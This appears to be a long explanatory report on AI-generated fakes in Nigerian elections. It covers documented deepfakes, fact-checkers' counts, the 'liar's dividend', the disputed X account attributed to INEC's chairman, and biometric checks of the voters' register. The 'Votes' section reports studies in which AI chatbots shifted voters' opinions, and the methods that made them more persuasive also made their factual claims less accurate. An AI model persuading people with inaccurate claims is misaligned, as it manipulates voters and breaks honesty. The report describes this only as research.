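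The two most-viewed clips in the table did not try to promote or smear a Nigerian candidate. Some fakes began as jokes or were originally labelled as made up. One video appeared to show the collapse of a flyover in Lafia that Tinubu had just opened. Anjorin traced it to a clip whose original caption said it was made with AI. AI detectors were inconclusive, but the video showed vehicles driving towards the collapse and human figures merging into each other. Africa Check also noticed that the voice in a fake recording of Tinubu attacking the BBC pronounced "Lagos" and "Nigeria" differently from the way he does.

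Other fakes look more like political work. Dubawa found that the account behind the Obi and Abacha picture regularly attacked Obi's supporters and advertised that it built and sold reputations. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), Lois Ugbede, an editor at Dubawa, says that AI-driven disinformation is becoming common in the present campaign and that parties are circulating images of inflated crowds to look popular. Inflating a crowd is a fairly mild lie by the standards of Nigerian campaigns, but it could help a losing party claim later that its victory was stolen.

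### Three recent state elections

The Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition, which includes Dubawa, publishes running logs of the claims it checks around each vote, and AI fakes are rare in them. Calling such fakes "commonplace" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that most election falsehoods now come from AI.

In Anambra in November 2025, Dubawa's *PRE-ELECTION FACT CHECKS* (2025) and the Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition's *LIVE-CHECK* (2025) covered 20 separate claims, none of which involved an AI fake. In Ekiti in June 2026, Dubawa's *PRE-ELECTION FACT-CHECK* (2026) and *LIVE CHECKS* (2026) covered eight claims, including a picture of a huge turnout in the state capital that two detectors rated 99% and 97% likely to be AI-generated. In Osun in August, the coalition checked five claims before the vote, 13 on the day (Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026*, 2026) and three the day after. The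 only apparent AI fake among these was a set of images of Donald Trump observing the election in the town of Ede.

AI accounts for two of the 49 claims, and for two of the 35 that were false, misleading or unproven. The other 14 were wholly or partly true. By comparison, 11 of the 49 relied on genuine pictures or footage from another time or place. One post in Osun presented the 2022 announcement of the governor's victory as the 2026 one. He won both times, so the result was correct even though the video was old.

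These counts probably understate the number of fakes. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they see public posts on X and Facebook more easily than voice notes in a closed WhatsApp group. In Ekiti, CDD Fact Check found another AI image, captioned as people queuing to sell their votes, that is in neither log. Peoples Gazette's *Accord Party, Adeleke's supporters circulating AI-generated governorship results* (2026) reported that the All Progressives Congress (APC), Tinubu's party, accused its opponents in Osun of sharing AI-generated results, but an allegation by the losing side isn't proof. Even if the true number of fakes were several times higher, old footage would still be a larger problem in these elections. The presidential election in January could be worse, because presidential campaigns have more money and there are more famous voices to clone.

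### Reach before correction

Amupitan has warned that fabricated content could reach millions of people before fact-checkers or officials establish that it is false, according to News Central's *2027 Polls*. The Benin City video shows that this is realistic. Its two million views would have reached 2% of the register if each had come from a different registered voter, but some viewers surely watched twice, lived abroad or were too young to vote.

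However, view counts cover only public platforms. According to Dubawa, 95% of Nigerians who are online use WhatsApp, where there is no public count of how many people see a clip forwarded between family groups. A recording could therefore reach far more people than anyone can measure, or far fewer than its notoriety suggests.

The 2023 rigging audio circulated for less than a day before the polls opened, and TheCable published its correction in that time. Nobody knows how many people came across both. How news organisations respond to a fake also affects its impact. Days before Ghana's December 2024 election, a supposedly leaked recording of Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia insulting voters spread on TikTok and Facebook. Local fact-checkers judged it probably inauthentic, and most Ghanaian news media did not report it, according to PolitiFact. This restraint was probably sensible, because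 an outlet that repeats a fake to denounce it may introduce it to people who would never have heard it.

### Belief

People are poor at telling cloned voices from real ones, but a voter who can't hear that a voice is synthetic may still doubt the story. The better experiments therefore measure whether people believe the event depicted in a recording happened.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested whether deepfakes are more convincing than other fake media in a study of 5,750 Americans. They invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren and presented them to different people as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written headline. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed that the scandal had happened, but the audio and text persuaded about as many. The results are worrying evidence of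 how easily people believe scandals, and they are also a serious objection to singling out deepfakes.

In an earlier British experiment, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. About one in six were deceived and roughly a third were unsure. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less afterwards. The fake Obama said things that were wildly out of character, which may explain why so few people were deceived.

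Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on Nigerian voters. Dubawa cites a figure that 68% of Nigerians admit to having believed and acted on fake news, but this covers falsehoods of every kind and counts only people who know they were fooled. The replies to the Obi and Abacha picture are more revealing, though anecdotal. In line with their politics, one user took it as proof that Obi had lied about never meeting Abacha, while an Obi supporter blamed Atiku's followers for doctoring it. Dubawa similarly thinks that the 2023 audio mainly strengthened the beliefs of people who already expected rigging. If that is typical, many of the people who believe a fake about a candidate would not have voted for him anyway.

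### Votes

In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui, Trilling and colleagues (2021) made a video in which a Dutch Christian Democrat seemed to joke about the crucifixion, and tested it on 278 people. Viewers liked the politician less but felt no differently about his party, except for a small subgroup that the researchers had aimed the joke at. The sample was small, and the study measured attitudes rather than votes.

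Conversations with AI models have had larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people chat with an AI model that argued for one of the leading candidates in their country. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In 2025, among 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

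*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Chatting with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a fixed message it had written. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

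These results are impressive, but they come from conversations that participants agreed to have and paid attention to, whereas a fake recording delivers one claim in 20 seconds. A Nigerian party could put a persuasive chatbot behind a WhatsApp number, but it would still have to get undecided voters to talk to it, which real campaigns struggle to do. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments in the United States and estimated that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nigerian voters have different loyalties, and some are surely easier to persuade, but there is no obvious reason to expect a single clip to do much better than a whole campaign.

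Tinubu beat Atiku by about 1.8 million votes in 2023. For a rough estimate of how far a fake recording could narrow a margin like that, suppose five million registered voters hear one that damages the leading candidate. At the 2023 turnout of about 27%, 1.35 million of them vote. If 40% of those voters believe the recording, and 5% of the believers switch from the leader to the runner-up, 27,000 votes move and the gap narrows by 54,000.

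A fake recording would have to shift fewer votes to change the result of a smaller contest. A few thousand votes can settle a seat in the House of Representatives. Local results also matter in the presidential race, because the winner needs at least a quarter of the votes in two-thirds of the states, and a candidate just above that threshold in one state could fall below it. Someone making a fake recording would therefore do best to target a place where the race is close, probably in the local language.

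### Evidence from other elections

Slovakia's election of September 2023 is the usual example of a deepfake changing a result. The fake recording may have moved some votes, but nobody has shown that it decided the election. It spread two days before the vote, during a legal ban on campaign coverage, and in it Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-European party, seemed to be talking with a journalist about buying votes. He lost to Robert Fico, whose party won by about five points. Dubawa mentions that Šimečka had been ahead in the polls, but Fico's party had led for much of the campaign and other polls still showed it ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that the popular account ignores why so many Slovaks were already receptive to such stories.

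Reviews of elections held in 2024 found little sign that AI fakes had decided the results. Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, judged that half of the cases had no deceptive purpose, and that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections, though the company has an interest in a low figure. The share in the Nigerian state-election logs was higher but still small, at two of the 35 false, misleading or unproven claims, or about 6%.

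In January 2026 George and Klaus reported a view among researchers that fears about 2024 had been "overblown", though they expected worse to come. Their main counterexample is Romania, where a court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after reports of a Russian operation that used AI and other digital tools. That case mostly concerned coordinated promotion on TikTok and undeclared spending, so it is better evidence about hidden campaigning than about fake recordings.

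The reassuring reviews have two weaknesses. They could not compare an election with the same election without fakes, so they could have missed a shift of one or two points. They also describe the tools of 2024, and faking a convincing video is much easier now. Global Voices has described Bangladesh's 2026 vote as that country's first "AI-saturated" election. The reviews still give good reason to doubt that a fake will decide the presidency, but they are of little use for predicting how many fakes there will be.

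### Harms that need few believers

INEC has also warned of harms that don't depend on shifting national opinion. Amupitan has said that fakes could discourage people from voting and set off panic or communal violence, allAfrica reported in November.

A fake announcement that an election has been postponed only has to keep people at home for a few hours. Unlike a change of mind about a candidate, a missed vote can't be reversed when the voter learns on Sunday that Saturday's election went ahead. One message sent to a few neighbourhood groups could noticeably reduce turnout at a polling unit.

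Fake withdrawals work in a similar way. Dubawa mentions a deepfake that showed a candidate in Bangladesh withdrawing just before the January 2024 election. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. She denied it and won with 63% of the vote. A candidate for a state assembly could not spread a denial as widely as a famous front-runner like Connolly.

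Nigerian voters also have good reason to take news of political defections seriously, so a cloned voice announcing one would sound ordinary. Two days before the Ekiti election, a minor candidate stepped down and endorsed the governor without his party's consent. In Osun, a man whom newspapers described as a factional party chairman withdrew his faction's support from its own candidate, and allAfrica's *Nigeria's Social Democratic Party Denies Endorsing Ruling Party Candidate* (2026) reported another disputed endorsement, which rested on a letter from a factional leader.

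Some fake recordings carry ethnic or religious insults. The Yelwata newsreader told people in a grieving district that the army valued cows above human lives. In another clip, an AI-generated voice of Tinubu said he would make insecurity worse in the southeast, Obi's home region. *How AI-generated voice of Tinubu and edited video of VDM* reports that someone had added the voice to a real video by an activist, and that the presidency called for the activist's prosecution. The fake therefore harmed the activist even though the government knew the president had never said the words.

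No AI fake has been documented as causing killings in Nigeria, although the Benin City video reportedly caused panic. Older methods have done more harm. In *Like. Share. Kill.* (2018), Yemisi Adegoke of the BBC reported that police said false posts and gruesome images on Facebook had contributed to more than a dozen killings in Plateau State. Some of the images came from other countries. Most people who saw the posts did nothing violent, but a few dozen angry men were enough to carry out the killings. Incitement to violence seems the most serious of the dangers, although AI is only one way of producing it.

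A sexual deepfake can humiliate a woman even if every viewer knows it is false. Weeks before Northern Ireland's 2022 election, a fake pornographic video of the candidate Cara Hunter spread on WhatsApp. She won by 14 votes, so she could have lost if a few more voters had believed the video. *Deepfake Pornography Goes to Washington* (American Sunlight Project, 2024) found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

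None of the fakes in the table is a sexual fake of a woman candidate, though Dubawa records an older sex clip aimed at a male Nigerian politician, Adams Oshiomhole. The absence of women from the table is weak reassurance, because a victim may prefer silence to a public fact-check that sends more people looking for the video. Sexual fakes could also discourage women from standing at all, which no study of votes would detect.

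### Vote-buying, violence and ordinary falsehoods

Many Nigerians would find it odd to worry about synthetic voices when party agents openly hand out cash. The coalition's logs support this view. In Anambra, two journalists saw vote-buying in several places. In Ekiti, a resident described vote-buying to the fact-checkers, who rejected a claim that the APC was not involved. In Osun, the fact-checkers confirmed that a man in an APC candidate's campaign shirt gave 1,000-naira notes to a group of women, and that a party organiser gave out rice while asking for votes. The rights group SERAP called on INEC and two anti-corruption agencies to investigate (Nwafor, 2026, *Osun Election*).

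Violence is a worse problem than fake recordings. Abdulrasheed (2026), in *#OsunDecides2026*, reported 73 violent incidents and 29 deaths before the Osun vote. The Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID) verified 13 fatal incidents between May and 13 August in its *Pre-Election Statement On the 2026 Osun State Governorship Election* (2026). The totals cover different periods and count different things, but both include deaths in a campaign for one governorship. CJID treats the information environment as a "second layer" of risk, which seems right.

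Researchers also have evidence from Nigeria that these older methods affect voters, but no one has comparable evidence from Nigeria about the effect of deepfakes. Bratton (2008), in *Vote buying and violence in Nigerian election campaigns*, used surveys to estimate that somewhat under a fifth of Nigerians had personally experienced vote-buying and under a tenth had experienced threats. Threats reduced turnout. Vote-buying strengthened party loyalty, although many voters took the money and voted as they liked. Collier and Vicente (2014), in *Votes and Violence*, worked with a campaign against electoral violence that visited randomly chosen communities before the 2007 elections. In those communities, violence fell and turnout rose.

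If INEC had to choose between guarding polling units and hunting for fake videos, it should guard the polling units. But it rarely has to choose only one, and a fake recording can itself endanger a polling unit. Before the Osun vote, INEC identified 385 security flashpoints in that state alone. A fake picture of Donald Trump in Ede can wait until the evening, but a cloned voice telling people near a flashpoint that their neighbours are stealing the ballot boxes needs an answer within minutes, even if only 200 people have heard it.

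## Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

If a party agent films an official altering a result sheet, the official can now claim that AI made the video, and some voters will believe him. According to allAfrica, the October communiqué warned that such denials could make the truth harder to establish.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2018) gave this problem its usual name, the "liar's dividend", in *Deep Fakes*. The two American law professors explain that because deepfakes exist, liars can more easily escape responsibility for things that really happened. This can work without anyone making a fake, as long as people know that convincing fakes are possible, so warnings like the forum's may add slightly to the problem.

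A denial is an attempt to claim the liar's dividend only if the evidence is genuine and the person denying it knows that. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his insulting remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had authenticated them. An official who dismisses a colleague's real voice note as a clone because he heard a poor copy and sincerely believes it is fake has made an honest mistake, though he misleads the public just as much.

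Many denials are also true. *INEC debunks report of Amupitan's resignation, says it's fake* (Onah, 2026) reports that on 14 November INEC dismissed a claim, shared as an image on social media, that Amupitan had resigned. He was still addressing the parties as chairman on 1 December. That denial was easy to check, but most voters cannot check a denial about a leaked phone call.

### Experiments on false denials

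In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether false denials work. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of an embarrassing remark that a real politician had made. The four politicians, two from each main party, had all left office.

In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement calling the story or video fake. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

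Two of these experiments compared written reports with videos of the same remarks. The second, in 2022, repeated the first exactly, with new participants.

| Politician's response | Written report, 2021 | Written report, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

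The figures show how much more support the politician got by denying the story than by staying silent. They are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, and political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium effect. In 2021, 44% of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial.

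Denials worked much less well against video than against written stories, so footage filmed by party agents may be harder to dismiss. This may not last. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the repeat, and AI video has become far more realistic since. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because politicians only had to deny a written story but had to claim that a video was a deepfake. The researchers did not test sound recordings, so their results don't show how well a denial would work against a leaked call.

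Two further experiments used only written reports and found similar gains. Blaming opponents helped even among people who supported the other party, though less than among the politician's own side. Why the denials worked is less clear. When the researchers asked directly whether the politician had really said the words, 44% of those who saw no response believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no clear change in belief, so some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back.

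The remaining experiment gives some reason to doubt that deepfakes have made lying more effective at winning politicians support. Its 2,996 participants gave politicians who blamed misinformation 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. But the advantage over politicians who flatly denied the remark without mentioning misinformation was only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Flat denials may also work better now that people distrust what they read, but the experiment could not test this. In separate work, the same researchers found that a fact-check could eliminate the support gained by lying.

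### The X account in the chairman's name

In April 2026, Amupitan was accused of dismissing genuine evidence. Screenshots showed the X account @joashamupitan replying "Victory is sure" to Dayo Israel, then the APC's national youth leader, who on 18 March 2023 had celebrated the party's success in a largely Igbo area of Lagos. The account had also apparently attacked supporters of Peter Obi and greeted Tinubu by his title, "Asiwaju". Amupitan was a law professor at the time, and in October 2025 Tinubu nominated him to lead INEC.

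The dispute concerns an account and screenshots of text, not a deepfake. INEC obscured this distinction on 10 April, when it called the allegation "a total fabrication" and warned that spreading "deepfake or forged social media interactions" was a crime. Anyone can fake a screenshot of a post without AI. In the American experiments, denials worked best against written evidence.

Even if Amupitan wrote the posts, he would not automatically lose his job. Adewole Adebayo, a presidential candidate in 2023, pointed out in Channels TV's *SDP’s Adebayo, Tech Expert Differ Over Alleged INEC Chair’s X Account* that the law bars the chairman from belonging to a party only at the time of his appointment. Adebayo thought a false denial would be more serious, because it would cast doubt on the honesty of the man who announces the results.

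FactCheckHub looked for a link between the account and Amupitan, and the investigative outlet ICIR republished its report as *Digital footprints link INEC Chairman to pro-APC X account*. The fact-checkers collected his public contact details, then used the account's permanent ID number to start X's account-recovery procedure, which displays the phone number and email addresses attached to an account with most characters hidden. One number closely resembled Amupitan's, and two addresses fitted his. FactCheckHub saw a connection, but said that proof of ownership would require X's records of log-ins and devices.

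This evidence is suggestive. Gbenga Sesan, who runs the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, argued that nobody could open an account with someone else's details without receiving the verification messages. His argument is strong if the full details match, but the hidden characters could differ, and an impersonator could have chosen an address that looked right when masked.

Daily Trust was less careful in a fact-check carried in Trust Radio's *INEC chair linked to X account; calls for resignation grow*. It rated the claim that Amupitan owned or operated the account "mostly true", while admitting it could not verify the phone link. It relied partly on posts from 10 and 11 April 2026 that sounded like a public official's. By then someone had renamed the original account and made it private, and a second account had taken over the handle. The posts probably came from the second account,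 so they aren't evidence of who was writing in 2023.

The same mix-up may explain why Peoples Gazette (2026) reported on 10 April that the account dated from that month and did not exist in 2023, which looks like an honest mistake. A day later, the outlet overstated the opposite case in *Joash Amupitan lied, digital footprint confirms INEC boss was pro-Tinubu, APC campaigner* (2026).

On 20 April INEC announced the findings of a forensic expert it had hired. *INEC chair* (Ajayi, 2026) reports that INEC's investigators regarded the timestamps as definitive proof of fabrication, because the screenshots dated the reply to 4:05 pm, thirteen minutes before the time marked on Israel's post (4:18 pm).

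Sesan responded the same day, saying that 4:18 was only the time when Israel last edited the post. He said in News Central TV's *Digital Rights Advocate Exposes INEC’s Investigation Flaws* that the public edit history showed the original went up at 4:02. If he is right, Israel posted at 4:02, the account replied at 4:05, and Israel edited his post at 4:18. INEC would then lose its main evidence of forgery, but this would not prove that the reply was genuine or that Amupitan wrote it.

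A separate paper by a group called DIHIL, TheNigeriaLawyer's *Forensic Research and Investigations* (2026), also relied on the discrepancy. It treated another screenshot, which showed the reply at 11:05 am, as a further sign of forgery. However, X shows times in the reader's own time zone, and 11:05 am in New York that day was 4:05 pm in Lagos. The paper also urged readers to confirm with chatbots that nobody had registered an X account with Amupitan's email addresses. His accusers had similarly quoted X's chatbot, Grok, against him. Neither side should have relied on chatbots, which cannot see X's private records.

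INEC also found no copy of the account from before April 2026 in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Sesan replied that the archive does not save everything, and he told Channels TV that he had found records of the handle in it. INEC accepted that the account dated from September 2022, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *INEC forensic probe uncovers how Amupitan was framed using fake X account*, so the missing copies cannot show that the account didn't exist before April 2026.

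INEC also could not find the reply on X. But the commission reported that the account had gone private on 10 April, and X shows a private account's posts only to its followers. The owner could also have deleted the reply.

The account-recovery test should have been more useful, but people who tried it disagreed about the result. INEC said it found no link to Amupitan's email address or phone number. DIHIL claimed that the masked details circulating online came from Yahoo's log-in page, not from X, while FactCheckHub said it had run its test on X. Sesan suggested in The Whistler's *Amupitan* that a search for the old handle would now bring up the newer account's details, which might explain INEC's result. It may be too late to repeat the test, because Daily Trust found that the original account's profile information had disappeared.

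INEC took the renaming and the "parody" label added to the account as signs of an impersonator trying to conceal what he had done. Sesan asked why someone who wanted to discredit Amupitan would hide the evidence. Either an owner who had been caught or an impersonator afraid of arrest might make these changes, so they are weak evidence either way.

INEC found at least seven fake Facebook and Instagram accounts in Amupitan's name, some dating back to 2018. This is better evidence for its case because it shows that people were impersonating him well before he became chairman. An impersonator in 2023 could not have known that he would run INEC, but a fraudster might have wanted to use a professor's name anyway.

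INEC published its main findings, but apparently not a complete report with the underlying data. *Forensic Investigation Clears INEC’s Chairman Amupitan Of Political Bias* (Okoro, 2026) described a forensic report "released" on 20 April, and Sesan was able to answer six numbered points. INEC would not name its expert, according to *INEC Withholds Identity of Investigator Linked to Pro-APC Post* (Soaga). In *Forensic Report On INEC Chairman Sparks Credibility Debate Among Cybersecurity Experts* (Idakwo, 2026), Charles Awuzie, who leads a cybersecurity team in Johannesburg, complained that the report disclosed no tools, methods or logs and called it "conclusion-heavy but evidence-light". He added that Amupitan could be innocent.

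The Digital Africa Research and Safety Lab, which monitors online threats to elections, pointed out in News Central TV's *INEC Trust* that failing to link a person to an account does not prove that someone else impersonated him. The lab said in its statement that it could not tell who had run either account and that only X could answer definitively.

Amupitan repeated his denial at Chatham House in London on 12 November. He said he had an independent report and had referred the matter to the police and the Department of State Services (DSS), the domestic intelligence agency. He had also tried to contact X but found he could not without an account, according to Innocent (2026), in *INEC chairman Amupitan denies operating pro-Tinubu X account*. His neutrality remains in dispute. On 30 November INEC rejected Obi's description of him as a "master rigger", according to Suleiman (2026), in *INEC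 rejects Peter Obi’s ‘master rigger’ remark against Amupitan*.

### The Obi and Oyedepo recording

Obi has faced a similar accusation himself. In early April 2023, five weeks after the presidential election, Peoples Gazette released what seemed to be a recording of a phone call in which he and Bishop David Oyedepo, founder of Living Faith Church, discussed the election as a religious war.

Obi and his spokesmen gave conflicting accounts of the recording. Obi called it "fake" and threatened to sue, according to a column in Peoples Gazette. Peoples Gazette's *Peter Obi's spokesman blames NCC for leaked call with Oyedepo* (2023) reported that his media adviser, Valentine Obienyem, called it "badly doctored" but accused the telecommunications regulator of leaking it. Both of Obienyem's claims can be true only if there was a real call to doctor. A campaign spokesman, Kenneth Okonkwo, said the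 recording was an authentic private conversation, according to SaharaReporters (2023). Another Obi spokesman told Peoples Gazette (2025) that Obi had never planned to sue, and that avoiding years in court did not make him guilty.

The Foundation for Investigative Journalism tested the recording with a detection program called Deepware and concluded that it was neither AI-generated nor edited. ICIR used the same program and also found no alteration, but warned in *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* that the program's effectiveness was in doubt. Because both tests used the same program, the second does not independently confirm the first, and detectors often make mistakes on recordings that have circulated online.

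PRNigeria (2023) also found no evidence of a deepfake, and checked what the men said against known facts. Oyedepo mentioned a talk called "Nigeria Going Forward", which he had given. Obi said he was in Onitsha, and he had posted on 23 February that he had just arrived there. Both details matched, although a careful forger could have found them online.

Sceptics asked why the recording began before Oyedepo picked up. A recording made on the caller's phone or by someone intercepting the call could well begin that way. Sceptics also objected that Obi votes in Agulu, not Onitsha, but he may only have been saying where he was.

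The recording is probably genuine. Okonkwo's statement is better evidence of this than the software results, because he was speaking against his own side's interest. But none of the examiners appears to have had the original file, so they could not rule out misleading cuts. Obi's denial was an attempt at a liar's dividend if the recording is complete, but Obienyem's complaint was justified if someone cut it to change its meaning.

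### What could settle such disputes

An examiner of a disputed recording needs the original file, preferably on the device that made it. Forwarded copies lose detail and may lose the date and device information. The examiner should first calculate the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so that others can confirm they are examining the same file. Awuzie noted that INEC's report contained no hashes. The phone company's records could also show whether the two men spoke and for how long, but not what they said.

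In the X account dispute, the original evidence is X's own data on who registered the account and who logged in to it. Adebayo suggested a court case or a National Assembly investigation. Either could be a way to request those records, although X might not produce them before January. Meanwhile, Amupitan could let an outside examiner search the Yahoo mailbox he mentioned at Chatham House. A registration message from September 2022 would be hard for him to explain. Finding no message would prove much less, because he could have deleted it.

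Both sides should accept the examiner, who should be named and should publish the methods and data with private details removed. INEC's experience shows why publication helps. When INEC disclosed the times of the post and the reply, critics found the edit history within hours. But it gave few details of its account-recovery test, so outsiders still cannot tell why its result differed from FactCheckHub's.

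INEC cannot settle the matter alone, even if it is right. Its technology director, Lawrence Bayode, sensibly promised in News Central TV's *INEC Denies Chairman Link to Pro-APC Post* that an outside expert's work would guide the commission's conclusion. But INEC had already called the allegation a total fabrication, and it then chose the expert and decided what to release. It would probably have denied the allegation whether or not it was true, so an undecided voter has little reason to believe the denial. The police and the DSS are not ideal judges either, because the posts praised the president, who appoints their heads.

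A dispute over a result sheet should be easier to settle. If a party agent publishes a photograph of a Form EC8A in January and INEC calls it fake, police officers and rival parties' agents should have their own copies from the same polling unit. People could compare the photograph with those copies without relying on the commission's word.

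## AI and the voters' register

INEC uses the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) to look for people who have registered more than once. INEC's *2023*, an account of a visit by a United Nations mission, explains that ABIS replaced an older system and compares more than fingerprints. A voter whose name INEC has wrongly deleted from the register has no evidence comparable to the copy of a result sheet that a party agent can show in a dispute, because INEC holds the fingerprints and photographs and compared them with its own software.

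### From a face to an alert

Officials register voters with an Android tablet that records each voter's personal details, fingerprints and face, according to INEC's *Innovations in Electoral Technology* (2025). Software then reduces each fingerprint and face to a template. A face template is a list of numbers, while a fingerprint template usually records where the ridges end or split. The Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) compares templates in pairs, scores each pair for similarity, and flags a pair as a possible duplicate if its score reaches a threshold.

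It can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, two different people score at or above the threshold. In a false non-match, two records of the same person score below it. Engineers measure each as a rate:

FMR(t) = share of pairs of different people that score *t* or more

FNMR(t) = share of pairs of the same person that score less than *t*

Raising the match threshold flags fewer pairs of registrations, so the software wrongly matches fewer strangers but misses more real duplicates. Deepfake detectors have the same trade-off. Reducing both errors at once requires better software or clearer photographs.

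### An illustrative example

In 2022 INEC had to check 12,298,944 new registrations against an existing register of 84,004,084 people, according to INEC's *Yakubu Optimistic About Improved National Security Before 2023 Polls* (2022). Checking every new record against every old one takes about 1,033 trillion comparisons. Suppose two million of the new records are duplicates. The error rates below are invented, because INEC does not seem to have published any for ABIS.

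| Threshold | False-match rate | False alerts | False non-match rate | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One in a billion | About 1,033,000 | 1% | 20,000 |
| Medium | One in 100 billion | About 10,300 | 3% | 60,000 |
| High | One in a trillion | About 1,000 | 6% | 120,000 |

Each new voter goes through 84 million comparisons, so even an error rate of one in a billion gives an honest newcomer about an 8% chance of at least one false alert.

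Checking faces and fingerprints together greatly reduces false matches. If each had a false-match rate of one in a million and their errors were unrelated, two strangers would match on both only once in a trillion comparisons. But requiring both to match might let a duplicate with one smudged fingerprint go undetected. How ABIS combines the two also seems to be unpublished.

allAfrica quoted Amupitan as saying at the October forum that INEC had "over 13 million records in our national register of voters". The same article gave the number of registered voters as more than 100 million, so he or the reporter probably misstated a figure of 103 million. The difference matters because checking 103 million records against one another takes more than 60 times as many comparisons as checking 13 million.

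### What INEC has removed

INEC has published how many new registrations it threw out in each of the last three rounds.

| Registration period | New records | Removed as invalid | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 15,317,872 | 1,034,141 | 6.8% |
| 2021–22 | 12,298,944 | 2,780,756 | 22.6% |
| 2025–26 | 11,088,238 | 1,608,660 | 14.5% |

INEC told the parties that the 2021–22 removals included under-age people and fake entries as well as people who had registered twice, so these figures don't count only duplicates. Biometric Update's *Nigeria's biometric voter system detects over 1M invalid entries* reported that about 45% of an early batch of registrations from that round was invalid, mostly because of double registration or missing information.

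The share of registrations removed more than tripled between the first two rounds, when INEC also switched to ABIS. The new system may have caught duplicates that the old one would have missed, or more people may have registered improperly. Local conduct probably mattered too. INEC's *COMPLETED VALID AND INVALID REGISTRATION 28th June 2021 to 31st July 2022* (2023) shows that officials rejected 59.8% of registrations in one state and 13.1% in another. Matching errors alone are unlikely to explain this gap, although bad cameras or poor training in one state could contribute.

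THISDAYLIVE's *INEC Removes 1.6m Invalid Registrations From Voters Register* (2026) reports that ABIS flagged 1,545,052 records in the latest round. INEC confirmed that 1,277,052 were invalid and left them out of the preliminary register displayed in October. It then examined the remaining 268,000, removing 217,722 and clearing 50,278. Further screening found 113,886 more invalid registrations.

allAfrica linked the review of the 268,000 cases to public complaints. But 1,277,052 and 268,000 add up to exactly the number that ABIS had flagged, so these were probably the remaining alerts.

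If all 50,278 cleared records were false matches and INEC judged the other alerts correctly, ABIS made about one false match in 22 billion comparisons, which would be a respectable rate.

### Duplicates in the old register

INEC has had less success with older records. According to allAfrica, the 2.4 million invalid entries that Amupitan announced on 1 December date from 2011 to 2023. They amount to about 2.6% of the register used in 2023. Innocent reported that some had strings of letters such as "AAAA" instead of a name, and that in other cases one name and photograph appeared on five registrations.

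INEC's chairman was much more confident in the register before the 2023 election. After complaints about under-age voters, officials went through the register line by line in 15 states and removed 21,000 names out of 37 million. He concluded that 99.94% of the register was "solid", according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria biometric voter register 99.94% solid with local tech, 10M new sign-ups*. A search for under-age voters could not support such a broad claim, and the later deletions show that the claim was wrong.

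Outsiders had also found suspicious entries. In *The Future of Voter Registration in Nigeria*, published by Yiaga Africa, Bichi counted 8,810 records in the 2019 registers for Bayelsa and Kogi that shared a name and date of birth with another record. Some may be duplicates that the software missed, while others may belong to different people with common names, especially if officials entered a default date for voters who did not know their birthday. Comparing fingerprints would settle most of these cases.

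### Invented voters

In late October, Nigerians looking through the online register found photographs that seemed to be AI-generated. allAfrica reported suspicious images from Etsako West in Edo State, and said that INEC's technology director, Lawrence Bayode, had linked some of them to registration officers with access to the system. INEC has since identified 54 officials in 10 states, 19 of them permanent staff, as allegedly involved in registration irregularities. Amupitan said that some had abused procedures meant for exceptional cases, such as people with disabilities.

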